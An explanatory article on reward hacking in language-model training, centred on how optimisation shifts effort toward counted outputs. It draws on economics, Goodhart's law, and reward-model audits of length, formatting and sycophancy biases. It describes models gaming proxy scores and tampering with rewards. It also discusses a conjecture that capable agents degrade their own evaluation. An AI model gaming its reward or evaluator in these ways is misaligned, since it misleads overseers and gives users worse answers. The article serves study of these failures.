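# Reward hacking by shifting effort toward the outputs that are counted

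## What does it mean for an AI system to shift effort toward what is counted?

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score without doing well at the task its designers intended. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The procedure may be a second model that predicts what people like, a checklist, or a suite of software tests. Any such procedure measures some properties of an answer and misses others, so a system can raise its score by producing more of what is measured while the other properties get worse.

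Suppose a developer trains a model to answer medical questions and scores each answer by the number of warnings in it. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe. The model could give one correct, checked sentence saying that the combination raises the risk of bleeding and that the patient should ask their doctor first. That answer scores 1. The model could instead list six warnings, five of them true but mostly irrelevant and one false (that food makes ibuprofen dangerous). That answer scores 6, so training favours it, even though the single sentence is better for the patient.

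In this example, the *proxy reward* is the number of warnings, the score that training raises, as distinct from the quality the designers want. Warnings are the *counted category*, a kind of output that raises the proxy reward when there is more of it. (The phrase is descriptive, not an established term.) Truth and relevance are *uncounted qualities*, things the designers want that the proxy reward does not reflect, or reflects too weakly. The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. *Effort substitution* is a shift of the policy's limited effort from uncounted qualities to counted categories. "Effort" means any scarce resource, such as room in the answer or computation spent on checking a claim. Economists developed a theory of effort substitution by employees, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies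 it to AI systems.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Few developers would count warnings directly. A more usual score comes from a *reward model*, a model trained on comparisons between answers to predict which answer people prefer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard procedure. The starting model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the two numbers into a probability:

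> P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the difference between the numbers matters. Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people actually made. (Technically, it minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function.)

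This loss has no term for the reason behind a choice. If the better answers in the sample happened to contain more warnings, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding warnings themselves. It can learn to reward length and formatting in the same way.

The next stage trains the policy against the reward model. For a prompt x and an answer y, with π for the policy and π₀ for its starting point, the objective is:

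> maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the *KL penalty*, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's current probability and its probability at the start. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

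The objective has an exact solution:

> π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

An answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove that this policy is optimal, we solve the formula for the reward r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and the formula's policy. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two policies are the same.

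Suppose the two answers about ibuprofen are the only possible ones, and the starting model gives the checked sentence 90% of the time. The list earns five more points of reward, so training multiplies its odds by exp(5/β). The list's probability rises from 10% to 23% with β = 5, to 58% with β = 2, and to 94% with β = 1.

The same formula explains what happens to truth. Two answers with equal reward keep their starting odds relative to each other. A list of six true warnings and a list of five true and one false both score 6, so if the starting model wrote faulty lists three times as often as clean ones, the trained policy does too. Nothing in the objective penalises accuracy. Accuracy falls anyway, because probability moves from short answers that were usually right to long ones that usually contain a mistake. (Real training only approximates this optimum.)

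*Best-of-n*, another method that recurs in the experiments, draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the KL distance from the starting policy grows only as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for a thousand draws.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely. The original version includes a KL penalty, but some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omits it.

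### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance by the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (0 points), while the owner values the first at 1 and the second at 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two choices of rooms are ranked in opposite orders.

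So an omission from the score need not do harm, but this offers little reassurance. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes every way of choosing actions at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if one of them is constant.

The informal definition also admits absurd proxies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives the example of the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising this score does make things worse, but nobody would have called it a proxy for the goal. The paper therefore requires that a proxy first correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, calling such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the starting policy. The warnings score could easily pass the correlation requirement, since ordinary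 medical answers with a warning may well be more careful than those without one.

A useful indicator can fail once somebody optimises it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant had distinguished, two of which fit the example well. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting for high scores partly selects for luck. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which the correlation held, for example from one or two warnings, which may be a sign of care, to forty, which probably are not.

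Goodhart's law is an adage, and how much harm comes from optimizing a measure depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, only a very weak form of the law holds. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases, and choosing the highest score does damage.

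Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As they optimised policies against the proxies, the gold model's score rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score under best-of-n fitted d(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/(2b). Under reinforcement learning it fitted d(a − b·log d). Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise would only slow the rise, so the fall implies either worse-behaved noise or another mechanism. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their training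 settings.

The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation and a synthetic judge. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has since reported the same inverted U for direct methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model.

That paper defines overoptimisation as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly decreases true reward. This definition describes the slope of the curve, whereas the one in *Correlated Proxies* compares the end of training with the beginning, so the two can disagree. For example, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a *rubric*, a checklist of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a *verifier*, the model that decides during training whether the answer satisfies each criterion. With a weak verifier, the policy's result on HealthBench,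 an external medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy was then worse than at its peak but still better than the model it started from, so whether quality fell depends on the point of comparison.

### Tampering and false credit

Effort substitution is easy to confuse with *reward tampering*, another way of earning an undeserved score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and explicitly excludes the gaming of a reward function. A medical model scored on how many warnings it writes would be tampering if it gained access to the file holding its score and changed a 1 to a 600, without writing any more warnings. Skalse and colleagues classify tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call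 the boundary somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle take the effects of tampering into account and forbid it. The boundary is still useful for choosing a remedy, because access controls can protect a file but don't stop a policy from actually producing more of what the file records.

Effort substitution differs from what Mahmoud and colleagues call *verifier failure*, where the verifier gives credit for something that is absent. Suppose a criterion requires a warning about internal bleeding, the answer mentions an upset stomach, and the verifier marks the criterion as met because the topic is similar. The count is then wrong, whereas in effort substitution the count may be right and the damage is in what wasn't counted. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger verifier greatly reduced false credit, yet judges working without the rubric still rated the trained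 model's answers below those of the starting model.

Crediting the false warning about food is a verifier failure if the developer rewards only *true* warnings. If the developer rewards any warning, true or not, the credit is correct, and truth is a quality the score doesn't count. The two problems also occur together, as when a policy writes more claims and the verifier misses the false ones.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups all of these together as cases where optimisation shifts probability toward outputs that maximise the proxy reward while degrading the true objective. It distinguishes exploiting surface features, such as length, from manipulating the evaluator and from interfering with the environment, such as by rewriting tests. Effort substitution overlaps most with exploiting surface features, but the extra output need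 not be superficial, since a policy can add substantive claims while neglecting accuracy.

### Three tests

A claim that a system has shifted effort toward what is counted contains three separate claims, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. **Is there an incentive?** Does the proxy reward rise when an answer contains more of the counted category and is otherwise no better?
2. **Did output shift during training?** Does the trained policy produce more of the counted category than the starting policy did on the same prompts?
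3. **Did independently judged quality fall?** Does a judge, test or metric that played no part in training rate the results as worse?

Researchers can show that an incentive exists without training a policy, by adding a warning to an answer and scoring it again. Hackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, is likewise a property of a pair of rewards and the available policies, and it doesn't determine which policy training will reach. A strong KL penalty can limit the effect of an incentive (with β = 5, the list of warnings reached only 23%). If the starting policy gives an answer zero probability, the answer's probability stays at zero in the formula, whatever its reward.

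Showing a shift requires counts from before and after training, and preferably a comparison run with a different reward, because other parts of training also change how a model writes. A shift may be harmless or welcome. For example, if the starting model gave too few warnings, giving more is an improvement as long as the added warnings are true and relevant.

Measuring quality requires a judge from outside the training loop, and the choice of judge determines which failures are visible. Mahmoud and colleagues kept a panel of three models from different developers out of training and had it score the same answers on the same rubric. Such a panel exposes credit wrongly given during training, but it misses whatever the rubric omits, so they also had judges rate the answers without the rubric. They treat the panel as a stronger reference, but not as the truth. Its members' agreement with human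 graders on medical and science answers was between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, measured by macro-F1 (an accuracy score that averages over the classes). A fall in such ratings also doesn't establish its cause. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score fell as the proxy score rose, which is evidence of lost quality by their chosen standard, but those two scores alone are not enough to identify what the policies had started to produce more of.

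## Why does optimisation move effort toward what is counted?

The theory of effort substitution comes from labour economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In earlier models, the worker had a single task, so incentive pay could only motivate effort and allocate risk. With several tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them.

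In the model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort is a burden to the worker. The employer sees only noisy measures of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured unit. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on the case where the burden depends only on total effort. An hour of drilling then burdens a teacher as much as an hour of discussion, but only the drilling raises the bonus, so a teacher who responds to the bonus moves every hour into drilling.

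When effort shifts toward what is counted, a bonus can be worse than no bonus. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worthless. If the homeowner pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor ignores detail and the job is worth nothing. A contractor on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer one task over another, and so does what the homeowner wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the fixed wage is the best linear contract here, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom think is plausible because people may enjoy working up to some limit.

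The case for a bonus is stronger when the tasks support each other. If the measure of basic skills is exact, the best bonus rate is:

> rate = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which extra work on creative thinking raises its own marginal cost. If B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the tasks compete for the teacher's energy and the best rate is 0.5. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is −0.5 instead, work on basic skills makes the creative work easier and the best rate is 1.5.

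Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, considered contracts that base pay on something other than the employer's actual goal. These contracts generally fall short of the best possible incentives, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk, and their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the goal. Economists came to call this problem *multitasking*. According to Prendergast (1999), recent empirical work had illustrated the problem, and its main prediction is that complex jobs will rarely have explicit performance pay.

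The argument depends on a limited resource, a score that responds to some uses of the resource more than others, and a process that favours whichever allocation scores higher. Reinforcement learning is such a process, so the argument can apply to a language model even though the model has no dislike of work to overcome. The fixed wage is harder to apply to a model. A contractor on a fixed wage still works, but a constant reward doesn't move a policy from its starting point. The nearest equivalent is to optimise less, for example with a strong KL penalty.

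### A proxy that omits some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when such a shift ends in harm. They describe the world by L attributes, and both a person's utility U and a constraint function C rise with each one. Only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so once C reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot increases a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) until the proxy can go no higher.

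By Theorem 1, if the process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. This is because, if a missing attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement together, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes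 equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

The final state in Theorem 1 isn't necessarily bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that it "may not even be suboptimal", and a system that started with 1 unit of everything would also end at 14.1, up from 4. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which harm is certain. For every level of utility u, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any u and any proxy that omits an attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that full optimisation pushes utility down to u or below. They also prove that this guarantee fails without compactness.

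The proof resembles the one for Theorem 1. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy value. From there the robot can lower the omitted attribute a little more and raise the proxy further, so it finishes outside the set.

Theorem 2 is about a proxy that never changes. A person who can replace the proxy along the way may do better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as ∂U/∂sᵢ divided by ∂C/∂sᵢ, roughly the utility gained per unit of resource. Suppose the person keeps the J most sensitive attributes in the proxy, the robot wastes nothing, and it moves slowly enough for the person to react. Utility then rises at every step until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. In the recommendation example this happens at 5 units each, and the person can switch the robot off with utility at its maximum of 20. (If the robot may waste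 resources, the best guaranteed result comes from switching it off immediately.)

This guarantee holds only if the person knows how much every attribute currently matters, including those outside the proxy. But designers often leave out an attribute like community well-being because they can't measure it. Developers who revise a reward during training face the same difficulty.

Optimising a fixed proxy can cause harm even without a resource limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a model with no effort budget to study how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The requirement is large when good outcomes are rare. It grows as each outcome becomes harder to attain, because the proxy must also rank the alternatives correctly when the best outcome is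 out of reach. If even the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being available, the requirement grows a millionfold. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which is rarely true, though an extension allows for clusters of equally good outcomes. They also prove, under a mild condition, that optimising a proxy with very little information can still do better than an uninformed baseline if the optimisation is weak enough. This fits the rise before the fall in the recommendation example.

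### Effective weights and the distortion index

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies the economists' argument to AI training. The paper describes an output by N qualities, of which the evaluation counts K, with K smaller than N. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among all N, and each quality rises with effort at a diminishing rate. The designers give quality i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each counted quality a reward weight rᵢ above zero. The policy then behaves as if it were maximising the sum of the qualities under these *effective weights*:

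> counted quality: λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ
>
> uncounted quality: (1 − λ)·wᵢ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score, rather than the designers' own objective, drives behaviour. The *distortion index* D of a quality is its effective weight divided by its true weight. It equals λ·rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a counted quality and 1 − λ for an uncounted one.

Under Proposition 1, an uncounted quality never receives more effort than it would under the true weights, the allocation differs from the best one, and total value is strictly lower. At the best allocation, a little extra effort is worth the same on every quality. Replacing the true weights with the effective ones makes effort on counted qualities worth relatively more, since every rᵢ is positive. Effort therefore moves toward them and, because the budget is fixed, away from the uncounted ones. Diminishing returns make the best allocation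 unique, so any departure from it loses value.

Suppose a medical answer has two qualities, accuracy and coverage of possible risks. The designers value them equally (w = 1), each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort is 1. An even split is best, giving a value of √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.414. Now suppose the evaluation counts only coverage, with r = 2. At λ = 0.5, the effective weights are 1.5 for coverage and 0.5 for accuracy. Optimisation then divides effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 2.25 to 0.25, so coverage gets 90%.

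| λ | D for coverage | D for accuracy | Effort on coverage / accuracy | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1.265 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.997 / 0.003 | 1.051 |

The paper explains sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) the same way. If raters struggle to tell correct but uncomfortable answers from false but pleasing ones, the reward model gives too much weight to pleasing the user, and the policy puts too much effort into it.

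However, the index is less reliable than the paper claims. According to its first corollary, a counted quality with D above 1 gets more effort than it should, provided all the qualities respond to effort in the same way. If the example has a third equally valued quality and the evaluation counts two of the three, with r = 2 and r = 4, then at λ = 0.5 the indices are 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and the shares of effort are 26%, 71% and 3%. The quality with an index of 1.5 should get a third of the effort but gets about a quarter, because its share depends on how its index compares with the others.

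Besides the limit on K, Proposition 1 also relies on the assumption that some quality has no weight in the score. The paper presents the result as holding for any evaluation that compresses N qualities into fewer numbers, and counts a single overall score as one dimension of feedback. But if the score for the medical answer were the designers' own total, coverage plus accuracy, it would compress two qualities into one number, and a policy that maximised it would still split its effort evenly, with no distortion. The distortion in Proposition 1 comes from the assumed zero weight. That assumption is usually realistic (a rubric may have no item for errors, for example), but it is an empirical claim about a particular score and doesn't follow from the evaluation being finite.

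### More tools, more qualities to check

Proposition 2 concerns agents, models that act through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Each tool adds at least one quality that designers care about, namely whether the agent uses it correctly. Some pairs of tools add another, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other. With T tools, and a fraction α of pairs that interact, the number of qualities satisfies:

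> N ≥ T + α·T(T − 1)/2

The right-hand side grows with the square of the number of tools. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* argues that evaluation budgets grow more slowly, in which case coverage, K/N, tends to zero. Suppose half of all pairs of tools interact, developers write three checks per tool, and N is at its lower bound. An agent with 10 tools then has 32.5 qualities and 30 checks, a coverage of 92%. With 50 tools, it has 662.5 qualities and 150 checks, and coverage falls to 23%.

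The paper concludes that hacking grows more severe without bound. Its proof assumes that distortion rises whenever coverage falls, which Proposition 1 doesn't show. Suppose all N qualities are equally valuable and each equals the square root of the effort put into it, with r = 2 for the counted ones and λ = 0.5. The policy then achieves 1.7% less value than the best allocation with 10 tools, 13.4% less with 50, and 4.0% less with 500. The loss is small with 500 tools because the score counts only about 2% of the qualities, so putting nine times as much effort into each of them takes little from the rest. With λ = 0.9 the losses are 3.5%, 44% and 54%, so their size depends heavily on λ, and the theory doesn't give its value.

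Counting qualities also ignores how much each one matters. If the 150 checks cover the qualities that account for 90% of the value, the 23% coverage figure is misleading. A single check on the final result can also reflect many interactions. For example, if an agent's report contains the right figures, the agent probably passed the right data between its tools. The paper derives the testable prediction that the same base model should lose more quality on unevaluated dimensions as it gets more tools, but doesn't test it.

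The paper also conjectures that an agent below some threshold of capability only reallocates effort within a fixed evaluation, while one above it would devote some effort to making its outputs harder to evaluate. Beyond that threshold, a more capable agent could leave its designers worse off. Productive work has diminishing returns, so the agent eventually gains more by degrading the evaluation. The paper acknowledges that the proof is incomplete, since it hasn't established that the net benefit of degrading the evaluation rises steadily with capability. The conjecture also assumes that evaluation never gets easier as agents improve, which would be false if, for example, better agents wrote proofs that a program could check.

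### Fixed effort and separate qualities

These results predict the direction of the shift but not its size. In the medical example, a λ of 0.5 reduces the value by 10.6%. If each quality were instead equal to effort raised to the power 0.1, so that returns diminished much faster, the same distortion indices would reduce the value by 1.6%.

In other settings, a small error in the reward leads to the worst available result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a valuable goal, and must then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the true rewards are −1 for the intermediate state and 100 for the goal, and the average wait is 100 steps. If the proxy wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, the agent earns 5 per step by staying there and only about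 1 per step by pursuing the goal. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. The paper compares this with an agent playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward gave credit for getting close, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

Proposition 1 also assumes that total effort is fixed, so any effort one quality gains must come from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead let the worker choose how much to do in total. Training can also raise total effort by using idle resources, for example by making a model reason for longer before it answers. Suppose the starting model spends 0.25 on coverage and 0.25 on accuracy, for a value of 1, and the trained model spends 0.9 and 0.1, for a value of 1.265. Accuracy gets less effort, but the answers are better overall. Proposition 1 compares the trained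 policy with the best possible policy, not with the one it started from, so it can't show that training made the answers worse.

The effective weights are also a simplification, because in them the part of behaviour that the score doesn't drive follows the designers' true weights. In actual training, the KL penalty instead pulls the policy toward the starting model, which may already neglect accuracy.

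The theory is weakest where work on a counted quality also improves an uncounted one. For example, looking up a risk in a medical reference improves both coverage and accuracy. Suppose each unit of effort on coverage also improves accuracy as much as a fifth of a unit of direct effort would. At λ = 0.5 the policy still puts all its effort into coverage, but the loss falls from 10.6% to 3.5%. If the fraction is a half, the loss is zero, because the designers themselves would put all the effort into coverage. Imperfect correlations can therefore remove the distortion, although the paper states that they only weaken it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's earlier bonus formula already accounts for such correlations, since it justifies a higher rate when tasks support each other.

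*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* uses the word "complements" for a different relationship, claiming that improving coverage makes lowering λ more valuable, and vice versa. It supports this with an intuition rather than a proof, and the accompanying formula implies the opposite. In the formula, a gap in coverage does more damage when λ is high, so lowering λ makes closing the gap less valuable, and the two improvements are substitutes. The medical example agrees with the formula. If the evaluation begins to count accuracy with the same r as coverage, the loss disappears, which is a gain of 0.363 at λ = 0.9, 0.149 at λ = 0.5, and nothing at λ = 0.

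The paper proposes calculating D before a system is released. Designers would estimate w by asking experts or users, λ by comparing the policy's behaviour with and without evaluation, and r from the gradient of the reward model. Estimating r this way is difficult because a reward model takes text as input, with no separate inputs for qualities such as accuracy or coverage. For models without accessible gradients, the paper suggests changing an answer and measuring how the score changes. This is more practical, but it requires edits that change one quality without affecting the others.

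## What do models learn when the reward imitates human preferences?

It is harder to tell what a reward model counts than what a developer's rule for counting warnings does, because the model can reward any property that helps it predict people's choices. Researchers have found reward models that favor length, lists, bold text, a confident tone and agreement with the user, even when these make the answer no better or hide that it is wrong.

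### How a surface feature becomes a rewarded one

Preferred answers tend to be longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to predict preferences by always picking the longer answer. This rule was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT (long answers to general questions, compared by people), 59.6% on Stack (technical answers, ranked by upvotes) and 63.1% on RLCD (dialogues in which a language model followed instructions to write a better and a worse reply).

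*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in several datasets. In about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 is the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 also more often chose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". GPT-4 favoured emojis and links too, but the paper did not find that preference in people.

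A reward model can learn to reward length even if no rater cares about it. Suppose raters always choose the more accurate of two answers, and the more accurate answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs. Suppose also that the reward model's estimate of which answer is more accurate is right 65% of the time, regardless of length. The scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss are then log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62 points for seeming more accurate and log(0.60/0.40) = 0.405 points for being longer. If bold text is as informative as length, and independent of it, it adds another 0.405. A long answer with bold text therefore scores 0.81, which beats the 0.62 for a short, plain answer that seems more accurate.

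These scores are the best possible predictions for answers like those in the data, but only until a policy learns to add words and bold text without becoming more accurate. The correlation that justified the scores then disappears. A reward model that detected accuracy 99% of the time would give 4.6 points for accuracy, so the 0.41 points for length would rarely matter.

Training the policy can also turn a slight tendency into a strong one. If a reward model scored answers only by length, the 55.7% figure for WebGPT would imply that the longer of two answers gets log(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 more points. Under the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.23/β). With β = 0.1, this is a factor of about 10, so if the two answers were equally likely before training, the longer one would have a probability of 91% afterward.

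Wang and colleagues call properties like length "survivor features", because they survive when training compresses many human criteria into a single score. They argue that optimisation moves toward these features because such features are easier to produce than better reasoning. A model that can write a list can add one to every answer, but to give more accurate advice about warfarin it has to get better at medicine.

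Singhal and colleagues found signs of this while training reward models. Over several passes through the data, they tracked each comparison's preferred answer score minus its rejected answer score. For most comparisons the difference stayed close to zero. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the difference was large and positive, and the shorter one when it was large and negative, meaning that the reward model was confidently wrong. The finished reward model for WebGPT was right 61.5% of the time, only about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

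Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues took a preference dataset, removed every comparison that contained lists or bold text, and then added pairs of answers that differed only in format, always marking the formatted version as preferred. Without the added pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test cases. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, added pairs making up 0.7% of the data raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

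Matched pairs probably teach a preference for a format far more effectively than ordinary comparisons, because the two responses differ only in format. The filtered data also contained no lists or bold text, so nothing in it contradicted the added pairs. A dataset in which lists often lose would presumably require more than 0.7% matched pairs. However, the starting figure for bold text was already 57.5%, so a reward model can favour bold text without having seen any in its training comparisons.

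### What audits of reward models have found

An audit scores a fixed set of answers with a finished reward model. To isolate a format, Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained it and removed it, producing 200 pairs per format that were otherwise identical. If a reward model ignored the format, the formatted version would win about half the time. This table gives the percentage of pairs in which it won, with ties counted as half a win:

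| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |

All four models gave higher scores to bold text, but their scores differed on other formatting. Adding emojis almost always raised Skywork-Critic's score and usually lowered FsfairX's. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately before combining them, was close to neutral on lists and emojis but not on bold text.

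A win rate measures how often a format raises the score, not by how much. If bold text makes every answer slightly easier to read, an ideal judge would choose the bold version 100% of the time. The bias does damage when the format outweighs something more important. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. In one, GPT-4 compared two solutions for the length of a building's shadow and ranked the more rigorous one first, then reversed the order when bold text was added to the other. Because the two examples were selected, they show that such reversals occur but not how often.

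These models date from 2024 or earlier. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models, at the time. Three others ranked near the top, and the fifth, based on the older DeBERTa architecture, dates from 2023. Most of their tests set a bias against correctness, so they show whether a feature can make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

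To test for a bias towards length, they used school mathematics problems. A language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, both averaging about 180 words, and then rewrote the correct one at about 477 words. The added length should not change how often the correct solution beats the incorrect one. To test for overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer and measured how much less often it beat a wrong answer stated directly. To test for sycophancy, they took only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the model then favoured the wrong answer.

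| Reward model | Correct answer wins, concise (%) | Correct answer wins, long (%) | Fall when correct answer is hedged (points) | Agreement with wrong suggestion (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

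DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually favoured the correct one when it was much longer, which is the familiar length bias. The four newer models had the opposite problem and favoured the correct solution 7.5 to 25 percentage points less often when it was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers of these models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the drop may instead come from padding or mistakes, which a small language model can add when it rewrites a solution to be longer.

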